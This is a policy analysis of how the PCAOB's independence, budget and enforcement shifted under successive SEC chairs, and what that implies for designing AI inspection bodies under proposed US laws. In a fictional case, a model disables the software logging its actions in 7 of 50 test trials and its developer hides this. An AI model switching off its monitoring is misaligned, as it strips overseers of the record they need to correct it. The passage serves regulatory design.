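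Gensler dismissed Duhnke in June 2021 and told the other members they could reapply for their seats. Before the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling, the SEC would have needed a hearing and proof of serious fault to dismiss him. Erica Williams became chair in January 2022.

Atkins took over the SEC in April 2025. On July 15 he announced that he had accepted Williams's "offer to resign", and she left a week later. Soyoung Ho (2025), in *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift*, cites a source who said that Atkins had first asked her to resign. Williams told her staff the same thing in an email, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms*. The SEC did not formally dismiss her, but it can dismiss board members at will, so a member gains little by refusing such a request.

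George Botic, a board member who had joined the PCAOB's staff soon after its creation, became acting chair. Atkins then advertised all five seats, although three of the remaining members had time left in their terms. CFO Brew (2026) reported that Mark Koziel, head of the AICPA, called this "a clear indicator" that they would not be staying. Atkins said he wanted members who would restrain spending and avoid "unnecessary costs" for the companies that pay the support fee.

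On January 30, 2026, the SEC named four new board members, including Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as chair. Botic kept his seat, while board members Kara Stein, Anthony Thompson and Christina Ho left. Christina Ho's term had expired in October 2025, but Stein's and Thompson's had not, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026). It is unclear whether Stein and Thompson resigned or the SEC dismissed them.

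| Change | How the seat came open | Could the old protection have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five new members, 2017 | Terms had expired | No |
| Duhnke, 2021 | Dismissal | Yes, without proof of serious fault |
| Williams, July 2025 | Resignation at Atkins's request | Yes, if she had refused to go |
| Stein and Thompson, January 2026 | Replaced before their terms ended | Yes, if they had refused to go |
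| Christina Ho, January 2026 | Term had expired | No |

The new members are filling the remainder of their predecessors' terms. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* gives the end dates as October 2026 for Steven Laughton, 2027 for Mark Calabria and 2029 for Kyle Hauptman. By elimination, Hauptman has Williams's old seat, so she left with more than four years remaining in her term. Laughton, who had been Christina Ho's legal adviser, needed the SEC to reappoint him within nine months of naming him. A member who needs reappointment that soon has little independence from the SEC, even without the threat of dismissal.

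Calabria and Hauptman both came from the Trump administration, where Calabria was chief statistician at the White House budget office and Hauptman chaired the agency that regulates credit unions. Hauptman did not join the board until August 10, 2026 (Deloitte, *PCAOB Swears in New Board Member*, 2026), possibly because Sarbanes-Oxley bars members from holding another job. By then the board had worked with four members for six months.

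Richard Chambers, an adviser at the software company AuditBoard, told CFO Brew that firing PCAOB members was almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair". Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, asked how the board could build institutional memory with "amnesia every four years". Even Colleen Boland, an accounting professor who disliked Williams's approach, called the swings in the board's agenda "breathtaking", though she hoped the newest members would improve how the board works.

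### Budgets and pay

| Year | Budget ($ millions) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384.7 | |
| 2025 | 399.7 | +3.9% |
| 2026 | 362.1 | −9.4% |
| 2027 | 350.0 (adopted by the board) | −3.3% |

The SEC had announced no decision on the 2027 budget by early December 2026. The delay does not indicate a dispute, since the SEC did not approve the 2026 budget until January 22, 2026. If it approves the 2027 budget, the PCAOB's budget will have fallen by about 12% in two years, before adjusting for inflation.

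Members appointed under Gensler made the first cut. In July 2025 Atkins said he expected the SEC to look at board members' pay when it reviewed the 2026 budget. Soyoung Ho (2025) reported in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* that in December the four remaining members voted unanimously for a smaller budget and large cuts to the pay for their own positions. The SEC could therefore change the board's spending before replacing most of its members.

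The chair's pay fell by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and other members' pay by 42%, from $546,891 to about $317,000. The old salaries had not changed since 2009. Atkins had long objected to the board's pay, and voted against its 2008 budget because it included a 3.3% raise. He said the new figures matched "the ethos of public service" more closely, according to CFO Dive (2026). Stein defended the old approach, which let the board offer private-sector pay to people capable of regulating a complicated profession.

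The pay cuts save only about $1.3 million a year, roughly 3% of the reduction in the 2026 budget, and their larger effect may be on who applies. A retired partner with a pension can accept a $317,000 salary more easily than someone in mid-career who would have to leave a job at a large firm, so the board may end up with more members at the end of their careers.

The 2026 budget was only about 4% below what the board had actually spent, because, as Botic pointed out, the board was already spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget. The board planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 over the year. Christina Ho wanted a deeper cut. She said the board had spent over 7% less than its budget on average since 2018, and that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025. On her figures, even a $350 million budget would be well above the level before that growth.

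The support fee fell from $375.9 million to $306.0 million, much more than the budget fell, probably because unspent money from earlier years covered some of the costs. Companies saved more in 2026 than the board did, but they cannot expect the same saving every year.

Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at Montclair State University, told CFO Dive that with the budget cut, "enforcement is what's really going to be squeezed." But King & Spalding, a law firm that advises auditors, noted in *The SEC's New SOX Group* (2026) that the reduced enforcement budget could still support a robust program.

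A shortage of money cannot explain the drop in sanctions in late 2025, because the board had the largest budget in the table at the time and was not spending all of it. Budget cuts could still limit the number of cases in later years. Investigations take a long time, so losing an investigator in 2026 may not affect published sanctions until about 2028.

### What the new board has changed

The clearest reversal concerns QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. The Williams board adopted it in 2024, and the SEC approved it that September. Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, voted against it. She agreed that the old rules needed replacing but said the board had rushed and that QC 1000 "still needs work" (Peirce, 2024).

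Her view prevailed once Republicans controlled the SEC. The standard was due to take effect in December 2025, but the board postponed it by a year in a notice published six weeks after Williams left (Federal Register, 2025). In September 2026 the new board adopted amendments that remove or soften several requirements. The SEC approved them on November 2, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The weaker version therefore takes effect on December 15.

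The most disputed amendment removes an outside check on the largest firms. Under the 2024 version, any firm auditing more than 100 public companies had to appoint at least one independent person to review its conclusions about its own quality controls. According to the PCAOB (2026), the amendments also do the following:

- exempt registered firms that do no work under the board's standards from having to design a quality-control system
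- require a firm that finds a fault in one audit to look for it in others only if the fault left, or could leave, the auditor without enough evidence or with the wrong conclusion
- shorten the time for keeping quality-control records from seven years to five

Logothetis argued that the outside reviewer would not have been independent enough to be worth the cost, because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could dismiss them. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, reports that Logothetis thought a real safeguard would need someone other than the firm to control the appointment.

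His argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to audits, because a company also pays its own auditor. Congress responded to that problem by keeping the audit and adding safeguards, including the PCAOB. The board could similarly have given itself a say in choosing the reviewers, though Logothetis saw practical difficulties in doing that at private firms.

Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for the board's investor advisers, said some form of independent challenge was essential. He thought the board had overstated the cost by comparing the reviewer with a director of a large public company, whose job is much bigger. He also thought it had ignored private equity investment in accounting firms, a growing source of commercial pressure. Botic would have considered keeping the reviewer for the five firms that audit more than 500 public companies. He doubted that cost was a serious problem for them but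 voted for the amendments.

QC 1000 matters for discipline because the board now relies heavily on quality-control charges. Cornerstone Research found such charges in 73% of 2025 auditing actions, up from about half in 2024. Those cases used older standards, and the requirements the board has now removed had never taken effect. The amendments therefore affect only charges that a future board might have brought.

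The new board has also changed its own organization. In late August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Duhnke's board went further when it eliminated both of its advisory groups. The present board has kept the two current groups and was seeking new members for them in September, according to the PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* (2026).

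Robert Rice, the director of enforcement, retired at the end of 2025. William Ryan, who had argued for open proceedings in 2022, ran the division until June, when the board appointed George Demos (PCAOB, 2026). In November the division split into the five specialized units described earlier, each with its own chief, lawyers and accountants. The units could give the division more expertise, but it is unclear whether it will bring more cases.

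Umesh reports that the board's new five-year plan directs investigations toward misconduct that causes "demonstrable financial damage". The board has limited staff, so it makes sense to start with auditors whose mistakes cost investors money. Firms had also complained that the Williams board fined them for innocent errors on Form AP.

A strict test of financial damage would exclude most of the board's recent cases. Only 13% of its auditing actions in 2024 mentioned that a company had corrected or might correct its accounts, and the share was lower in 2025. The board fined KPMG's Dutch firm over exam cheating without having to show that an investor lost money. James Gately, whose files the inspectors never saw, would also have avoided discipline under such a test.

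Financial damage often becomes visible only after a company fails, too late to protect its shareholders. But the board may apply its new test loosely. When Duhnke's board appointed its own enforcement director, it promised in the International Accounting Bulletin a similar focus on "the greatest risk to investors". That board still sanctioned some auditors whose clients' accounts turned out to be right.

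### Enforcement under each chair

The table groups the auditing actions by chair to make the swings easier to see. It leaves out 2021, when Duhnke led the board for only part of the year.

| Period | Chair | Auditing actions | Actions per year | Total fines ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | James Doty | 43 | 43 | 4.9 |
| 2018 to 2020 | William Duhnke | 58 | 19 | About 5 |
| January 2022 to July 22, 2025 | Erica Williams | 134 | 38 | 83.0 |
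| July 23 to December 2025 | George Botic (acting) | 5 | 11 | 0.3 |

(The fines for Doty and Duhnke include small amounts from cases about filings and cooperation.)

Auditing actions fell from 43 in 2017 to 22 in 2018, Duhnke's first year. They stayed low, at 24 in 2019 and 12 in 2020, for longer than would be expected while five new board members learned the job. The pandemic can account for only the 2020 figure. In 2025 the board completed 28 auditing actions before Williams left and five afterward, and more than 98% of the year's fines came before she left.

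In both 2017 and 2025, a new President took office months before the board changed. The Doty board finished as many cases in Trump's first year as it had in 2016. In 2025 the board finished only two cases of any kind before the inauguration, according to Soyoung Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Enforcement Higher During Biden Years Than Trump's First Term*, so nearly all of the 28 came under Trump. The number of sanctions fell only after the chair left. This is the best evidence that the board's leaders affect enforcement, and it suggests that a board can resist a new administration until the SEC replaces those leaders.

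Of the 101 auditing actions that Cornerstone Research counts under the first Trump administration, 43 came in Doty's last year, before Clayton's appointees took over. Comparing that total with the 124 under Biden therefore makes the difference seem modest and hides the drop in enforcement after the board changed.

Fines changed much more than the number of cases. Under Williams, the board imposed 76% of all the fines for auditing failures in its history. Without the $25 million fine on KPMG's Dutch firm, the total under Williams would still be $58 million, more than twice the combined total under all other chairs.

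The share of respondents who paid a fine may be the better measure of what leaders want, because it does not depend on how many cases end in a given year. It was 59% under the first Trump administration and 97% under Williams. The board must have decided to fine people it would earlier have only suspended or censured. But her board also had the advantage of access to firms in China, which Duhnke's lacked.

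Sanctions also jumped just after Gensler dismissed Duhnke. The board finished three auditing actions in the first half of 2021, 13 between July and September, and only two in the last quarter. Investigators could not have started and finished the 13 cases from July to September so quickly, so an acting chair must have completed work that began under Duhnke. The new leaders may have been readier to approve settlements, or a batch of similar small cases may have been ready at the same time.

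### Other explanations for the fall in 2025

The fall after Williams left looks less dramatic beside the same months of the year before.

| Auditing actions | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 19 |
| 2023 | 8 | 29 |
| 2024 | 30 | 10 |
| 2025 | 24 | 9 |

Only five of the 33 auditing actions of 2025 came after Williams left on July 22, compared with about 15 if they had been spread evenly through the year. But the board had also finished just ten in the second half of 2024, when she was still in charge. It finished 18 in the first quarter of each year, the most in any quarter of its history. Enforcement would therefore have appeared to drop sharply after a chair's departure in July of either year.

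That clustering is too recent to count as a normal seasonal pattern. The board finished three auditing actions in the first quarter of 2022 and one in the first quarter of 2023, and it was much busier in the second half of both years than in the first. Something seems to have changed in mid-2024. The board finished 59 auditing actions from July 2023 to June 2024 and 34 over the next twelve months, so enforcement had already dropped by more than 40% while Williams was still chair.

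The Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Jarkesy* on June 27, 2024, almost exactly when the slowdown began. The ruling gave respondents a new argument against fines imposed without a jury, and some may have become less willing to settle. Soyoung Ho (2025) reported in *Legal Challenges Hamper SEC, PCAOB Enforcement Against Auditors* that the consulting firm Brattle also connected the slow second half of 2024 with legal challenges. But the ruling cannot fully explain the slowdown, because the board settled a record number of cases in early 2025.

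Staff may also have hurried to finish cases while Williams could still approve them, since everyone expected Atkins to replace her. Firms close to a settlement might have wanted certainty too. If so, some of the 28 cases would otherwise have ended later in the year, and the contrast between 28 and five exaggerates the change in policy. Such a rush doesn't explain the equally busy first quarter of 2024, when nobody knew who would win the election.

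Large groups of similar cases account for much of the difference in fines. According to New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA, 2025), four foreign members of the Big Four networks whose staff had shared test answers accounted for $11.25 million, or almost two-thirds, of the fines in the first nine months of 2025. Fines would have fallen under any chair once those cases were over. Excluding those cases, though, the board still imposed about $6 million in fines before Williams left and $0.3 million after.

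Sweeps also depend partly on the board's leaders, who decide whether to start another one. If the new leaders stopped the sweeps, that was one way the change of chair reduced enforcement.

Enforcement fell at the SEC at the same time. The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing cases against companies and auditors in 2025, 68% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. A common cause, such as the *Jarkesy* ruling, could have slowed both regulators. The 43-day government shutdown that autumn may also have delayed PCAOB cases that needed coordination with SEC staff, although the board itself could stay open. But the SEC also had new leaders that year, and they chose the PCAOB's leaders, so the parallel fall is at least as consistent with political direction as with an outside cause.

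Better audits are an unlikely explanation. Inspectors found fewer deficient audits in 2024 and 2025, but the sanctions of late 2025 would mostly have concerned audits from earlier years.

The 2025 count is weak evidence of a change in policy because it covers only five months under a temporary chair. The long fall under Duhnke and the sharp rise in fines under Williams are much stronger evidence. A chair who wants less enforcement can let cases lapse, and under the secrecy rules nobody outside the board would notice. Outsiders could judge the latest change better if the board published how many investigations it opened and closed each year.

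### Cases that may move to the SEC

The board published no sanctions between February 10, 2026, when Logothetis took office, and the end of March, according to King & Spalding. Seven weeks without a published sanction do not prove much, since Williams's board finished only three auditing actions in the first quarter of 2022 and later imposed record fines. The enforcement staff had also shrunk considerably over the previous year, and Demos had not yet arrived.

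Meanwhile, the SEC was hiring people to investigate auditors itself. On August 5 it announced a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit in its enforcement division to pursue misconduct in accounting and auditing (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026). This is probably the group whose job advertisements King & Spalding's lawyers studied in March. They expected the group to take over a large part of the board's enforcement work and perhaps some of the board's staff.

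They also expected the SEC to concentrate on fraud and the worst failures, and to leave alone most of the technical breaches that the Williams board had punished. Most auditors would face less risk of a sanction, but those the SEC did charge would lose the confidentiality and extra level of appeal that they had in the board's proceedings. Investors would hear about such cases sooner, but there might be far fewer of them. The SEC has brought 50 separate cases against auditors since the start of 2021, and the board has brought nearly four times as many.

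The SEC would struggle to do the board's work abroad because it lacks the board's agreements with foreign regulators. King & Spalding therefore expected the board to keep foreign cases and those against firms that obstruct its inspections. If the work divides that way, the board's case count for 2026 could fall simply because the SEC has taken the American cases, so a fair comparison with earlier years will have to count both regulators' cases.

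## How to protect an AI inspection body from the same weaknesses

Several proposals in Congress would make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors and have a public regulator oversee those auditors, much as Sarbanes-Oxley did with accounting firms. The proposals do much to keep the auditors independent of the companies but less to keep the regulator independent of each new administration, which is where the PCAOB proved weak.

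### Proposals that resemble audit oversight

Researchers were drawing lessons from financial auditing before these bills existed. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues compared outside audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account, and that much depended on the institutions around the auditors.

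The current proposal closest to the PCAOB is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department license private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a developer does enough to prevent catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need this review. Those with a tenth of that spending and much smaller revenues would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety rules.

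Under the bill, as in accounting, a private organization checks the company and a public body supervises the private organization. The blog Policy Gradients likes this arrangement because it uses the industry's specialists and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises the competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke their licenses. Nat Purser of AVERI, another group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases. These are good reasons to prefer licensed verifiers to a fixed test, but they depend on whoever runs the Commerce Department wanting to revoke a license when a verifier does poor work.

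The supervision of verifiers looks weaker than the PCAOB's supervision of audit firms. The July text forbids verifiers to knowingly misrepresent their findings but sets no fine, so the main penalty is losing their license. If only three verifiers hold licenses, revoking one could leave some developers with nobody to assess them, so a regulator might hesitate even over a serious lapse. An AI regulator would need lesser penalties as well, as the PCAOB has.

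The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim proves that willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Accounting firms have no such immunity, and PwC paid $335 million over its Colonial audits. Some protection may be necessary before anyone will enter the business, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a small verifier. But private lawsuits have punished audit failures that the board did not, and the bill would remove most of that threat for verifiers.

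A much thinner version is already in place. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four things:

- internal controls on its models
- a team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
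- an independent committee of directors that receives the auditors' reports

A public company's accounts go through much the same layers, but the accord leaves out the regulator. Nobody licenses or inspects the outside auditors, and the companies hire them, so the accord resembles accounting before 2002. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms in much the same way.

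The companies agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" for the directors' committee to hold a first review by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

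Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed these dates. As SEC chair in 2017, he appointed an entirely new PCAOB. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The President can dismiss both men.

### Who controls the existing and proposed bodies

| Body | Who can remove its head | Who controls its money | When findings become public | Who can block or delay a sanction |
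|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | SEC, at will | SEC, every year | Contested sanctions, after any SEC stay ends | Respondent, by appealing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce secretary | Congress and the Commerce Department | When it chooses | It cannot impose any |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its parent department | UK government | When it chooses | It cannot impose any |
| European Commission | European Parliament, by dismissing all the commissioners | Parliament and member states | No fixed date in the AI Act | EU courts |
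| White House Accord | President, for the task force | Developers pay the auditors | No date set | It has no sanctions |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Congress, apart from a narrow fee | Redacted reports, within 30 days | Attorney General, by not suing, and the courts |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the least secure position of any body in the table. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it without asking Congress. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte, would have established the center by law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The draft would have provided $100 million a year for three years plus licensing fees, ArcaMax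 reported, but it would also have ended the center's authority three years after enactment. A regulator whose authority is due to expire has to keep the goodwill of the legislators who will vote on renewing it, including those whom developers lobby.

The July FRONTIER text does not mention CAISI and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates this position. The President appoints the department's other under secretaries with the Senate's consent. Senate confirmation wouldn't prevent a dismissal, but it would make it harder to install a compliant successor quickly. The post also objects that the text gives the office no appropriation and no special authority to hire technical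 experts, even though most of its regulations are due within 180 days.

The UK government created its AI Security Institute in 2023 without a statute, and the institute tests models with the developers' cooperation. Since it punishes nobody, companies have little reason to attack it or to demand secret hearings. But they can refuse it access, so its staff have to consider how a harsh report will affect future access. The PCAOB never had that problem, because registered firms must let its inspectors in.

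Only the European Commission has strong legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament can dismiss the commissioners only all together and by a two-thirds majority, so it can hardly punish them for a single case. But the commissioners are politicians who also handle trade and industrial policy, and the office that runs AI cases is part of their administration. A commissioner who wants a trade deal with Washington may be reluctant to pursue a case against an American developer.

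Two newer American bills would go further than FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER bill and finds that all three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, and both it and MONITOR would rely on private verifiers.

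MONITOR would reverse the incentive to delay that the PCAOB's rules create. A developer waiting for permission loses sales every week, so it would have a strong incentive to hand over its test results quickly. But requiring approval would also give constant leverage over the companies to the commerce secretary, who could cite a need for more tests to hold up the product of a company that had annoyed the President.

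All three bills depend on officials whom the President can dismiss directly or through the secretary. Given the removal rulings of June 2026, Congress probably can't change that for a regulator with such broad powers. The useful protections are therefore those that still work after a new administration replaces the person in charge.

### A developer that hides a test result

Suppose Calder Systems, a fictional developer, tests a new model before release. In 7 of 50 trials, the model switches off the software that records its actions. Calder reports publicly that it found no attempts to evade monitoring during testing. Hospitals and banks start using the model, and four months later a former employee tells an inspection body about the seven trials.

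The table compares what happens under the PCAOB's rules and under an open rule. It assumes that the hearing ends six months after the charge, that each side uses all the time the PCAOB's schedule allows, and that the body's leaders, who have no deadline, take another six months to decide.

| Months after the charge | Step | PCAOB rules | Open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Body charges Calder | Secret | Public, without technical details |
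| 6 | Hearing ends | Secret | Public, except for sensitive evidence |
| 11 | Hearing officer rules against Calder | Secret | Public |
| 21 | Body's leaders agree and order a correction | Secret | Public, and the order takes effect |
| 22 | Calder appeals | Case appears in public files, but the order is on hold | Order stays in force |

These assumptions are conservative, since Mark Laccetti's case took about three times as long to reach the public record. Even after 22 months, Calder would probably have replaced the model, perhaps more than once, and the hospitals would learn that they had relied on a false report about a product they no longer used.

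The July FRONTIER text would have the charge heard in public, because the case would go to court. It bans knowingly false statements in a developer's report on a new model, including statements about the results of risk tests. The Attorney General would sue, and a complaint in federal court is normally public from the first day. The penalty could be up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. If a judge agreed that Calder's violation continued for as long as the false report stayed online, the penalty for 120 days could reach $120 million. The PCAOB's limit for one deliberate violation by a firm is about $26 million.

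But Calder may be innocent. Perhaps its engineers found that in the seven trials a faulty test script, not the model, had switched off the recorder. The bill excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith, so Calder should win in court. By then it could have lost many customers, since a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, which is far easier than changing auditors. A rule that makes proceedings public should at least require the regulator to publish Calder's answer beside the charge and give a dismissal the same prominence. Calder would be better off under the PCAOB's rules, because the public would never hear of the charge or the dismissal.

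Someone also has to find the hidden result. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident". But the bill's definition of that term excludes a model's deception during tests designed to provoke such deception, so it may not cover what the former employee saw.

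A licensed verifier might come across the seven trials, because Calder would have to show it unredacted records. The verifier would have to describe any serious failure in its report to the regulator. It would not have to refer the false statement for prosecution, because under the text a verifier "may" refer violations, and it might be reluctant to do so while Calder is paying it. Changing "may" to "shall" would help by making referral mandatory.

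### Money that does not depend on a yearly vote

The PCAOB has a compulsory support fee, but the SEC still decides each year how much the board may spend. An AI inspection body could instead have a fee that the law sets, for example as a share of what each developer spends on its most advanced models. A commerce secretary who wanted less inspection would then have to ask Congress to change the law. The US House of Representatives text of July, by contrast, would limit the fee to the cost of registering developers, and the licensing of verifiers would depend on whatever money Congress chose to provide.

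However, a guaranteed income removes a useful check. The PCAOB's budget grew quickly before 2025 and its chair earned more than the President does, so it is reasonable to want someone who can refuse a budget increase. A formula could also work badly in an industry that grows this fast. If the fee were a thousandth of AI spending and spending doubled in a year, the inspectors' income would double whether or not their workload did. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's fee, while an AI fee might come from half a dozen, so a single merger could leave the inspectors short of money.

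A five-year budget with a legal minimum and maximum would answer most of these complaints. Legislators could still review the body's spending, but not every year, and a President who took office early in the cycle would be bound by the figure for most of a term. The budget wouldn't protect against a head who leaves posts empty and returns the money. The PCAOB had plenty of money in late 2025 but finished very few cases.

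### Publication by a fixed deadline

Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer would have to publish a redacted version of each verifier's report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The verifier would send the full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording with the regulator first. This is an improvement on the PCAOB's treatment of quality-control criticisms, which firms can often keep private.

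Redaction is the weak point, because the developer decides what to black out and the regulator reviews that choice only if an official, such as the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general, requests it. Allowed reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity and the developer's own "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover almost anything in a safety report. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports held by the government from the Freedom of Information Act.

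Developers have a serious objection to any short deadline. A report may describe a flaw that lets people extract instructions for making a pathogen, and 30 days may be too little time to fix it. Redacting the flaw protects the public but may leave readers with no useful information. A short deadline may also encourage verifiers to write blandly, because they know that a company's customers and rivals will read the report.

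Publishing the conclusion separately from the details would help. The name of the developer and model, whether the safeguards were adequate, and whether the developer has promised a repair should rarely give an attacker anything useful, so the inspection body could publish them on day 30 without exception. It could withhold the attack technique until someone other than the developer certifies that the flaw is gone. The same approach works for charges.

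Publication should also be automatic, because officials have their own reasons to keep information secret. A June 2026 executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the framework secretive. Some of that secrecy surely protects real intelligence methods, but outsiders can't easily tell which part.

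### Sanctions that take effect during an appeal

FRONTIER's most severe measure has no automatic stay like the PCAOB's. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the company on receipt and remain in force during a court challenge unless the judge suspended it.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide within the next 30. Before the provisional order expired, the secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, but only after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Each renewal would need a new finding. A developer could therefore face up to 135 days of suspension before the first renewal. By contrast, the PCAOB's sanctions against Laccetti had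 no effect for nearly 21 months after the board imposed them.

An innocent developer would suffer badly, because rivals constantly bring out new models and winning in court later would not bring back the customers lost over four and a half months. The safeguards in the bill are also fairly weak. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) stresses that the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. But the secretary also decides who has won, and the courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and Congress would receive a copy of both within three days.

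Whether a sanction takes effect during an appeal should depend on the type of sanction. A fine can wait, because the company can pay it just as well a year later, but an order to stop using a dangerous model or correct a false safety report needs to take effect immediately. FINRA already divides its sanctions in roughly this way. For stop orders, quick access to a judge would protect the developer better than a stay. A judge could confirm or lift the order within, say, ten days, before the secretary holds a full hearing.

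### Inspections that the law requires

A new PCAOB chair can let investigations lapse but must continue the inspections that the statute requires. An AI law could likewise require an inspection before each major release and after every serious incident.

The July bill places most of its fixed duties on private parties. Verifiers would have to report at least every six months, and compliance auditors every year. After a serious incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment but would not have to, so an under secretary who did not want to know the results could choose not to order one.

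Required inspections can still be shallow. An understaffed body might visit each developer on schedule but run the same twenty tests every time. Developers would learn to pass those tests, and inspectors would have less time to investigate unexpected results. The PCAOB's schedule does not prevent this either, since its inspectors choose which audits to review and how strictly to judge them. A law could also require inspectors to repeat some of the developer's own tests and publish any differences in the results, which would have caught Calder.

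Duties are useful partly because courts can enforce them. American judges rarely force an agency to bring a case, but they can order it to take a specific step that a statute requires by a certain date. They can do so only if someone with the right to sue asks them to, so the law should say who has that right.

### State and foreign inspectors

A second inspector can act when the first one won't, but it needs to answer to different people. Audit regulation had two inspectors, the PCAOB and the SEC, but the SEC picks the PCAOB's leaders, and enforcement fell at both in 2025. State attorneys general would be a better backup for an AI inspection body than another federal office, because voters elect most of them directly.

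The July text would let states receive reports and sue for penalties. But once the US Attorney General sues a developer, no state could start a case over the same violation, and any existing state case would stop. The state case could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. An Attorney General friendly to the developer could therefore sue, accept a small settlement that counts as a binding decision, and perhaps end a much stronger state case. Congress could close this gap by letting states object to a settlement in court.

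The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked senators in September for mandatory, independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors have moved in that direction, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

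Developers can reasonably complain about answering to fifty states. Two inspectors may want the same test done differently, and a company could put more effort into reconciling their forms than into safety. Every additional copy of a model's test results is another target for thieves. The Washington Examiner reported that industry critics objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data sharing. One answer is to give states their own power to sue but let them rely on the federal verifier's file, so that they can enforce the rules without repeating the tests.

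Foreign inspectors are even more independent of an American President, and the European Commission can examine an American model offered in Europe even if the US government objects. But the Commission's remedies apply mainly to the European market. An American developer could withhold a model from Europe and keep using it at home, and the US government might keep the most sensitive test results secret from all foreign officials. The PCAOB spent more than a decade getting access to Chinese audit firms, so agreements on access to AI developers may also be slow.

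### Courts as a backstop

The President cannot fire federal judges, a protection no regulator can now count on. FRONTIER makes good use of this by sending civil penalty cases to court. This also opens the cases to the public and avoids the current dispute over whether the PCAOB can impose fines without a jury trial.

It also gives control to the Attorney General, who answers to the President. A judge can decide only the cases that someone brings, so if the Attorney General declines to sue Calder, only the opted-in states can put the case before a court. Despite its faults, the PCAOB can charge a firm without asking the Justice Department.

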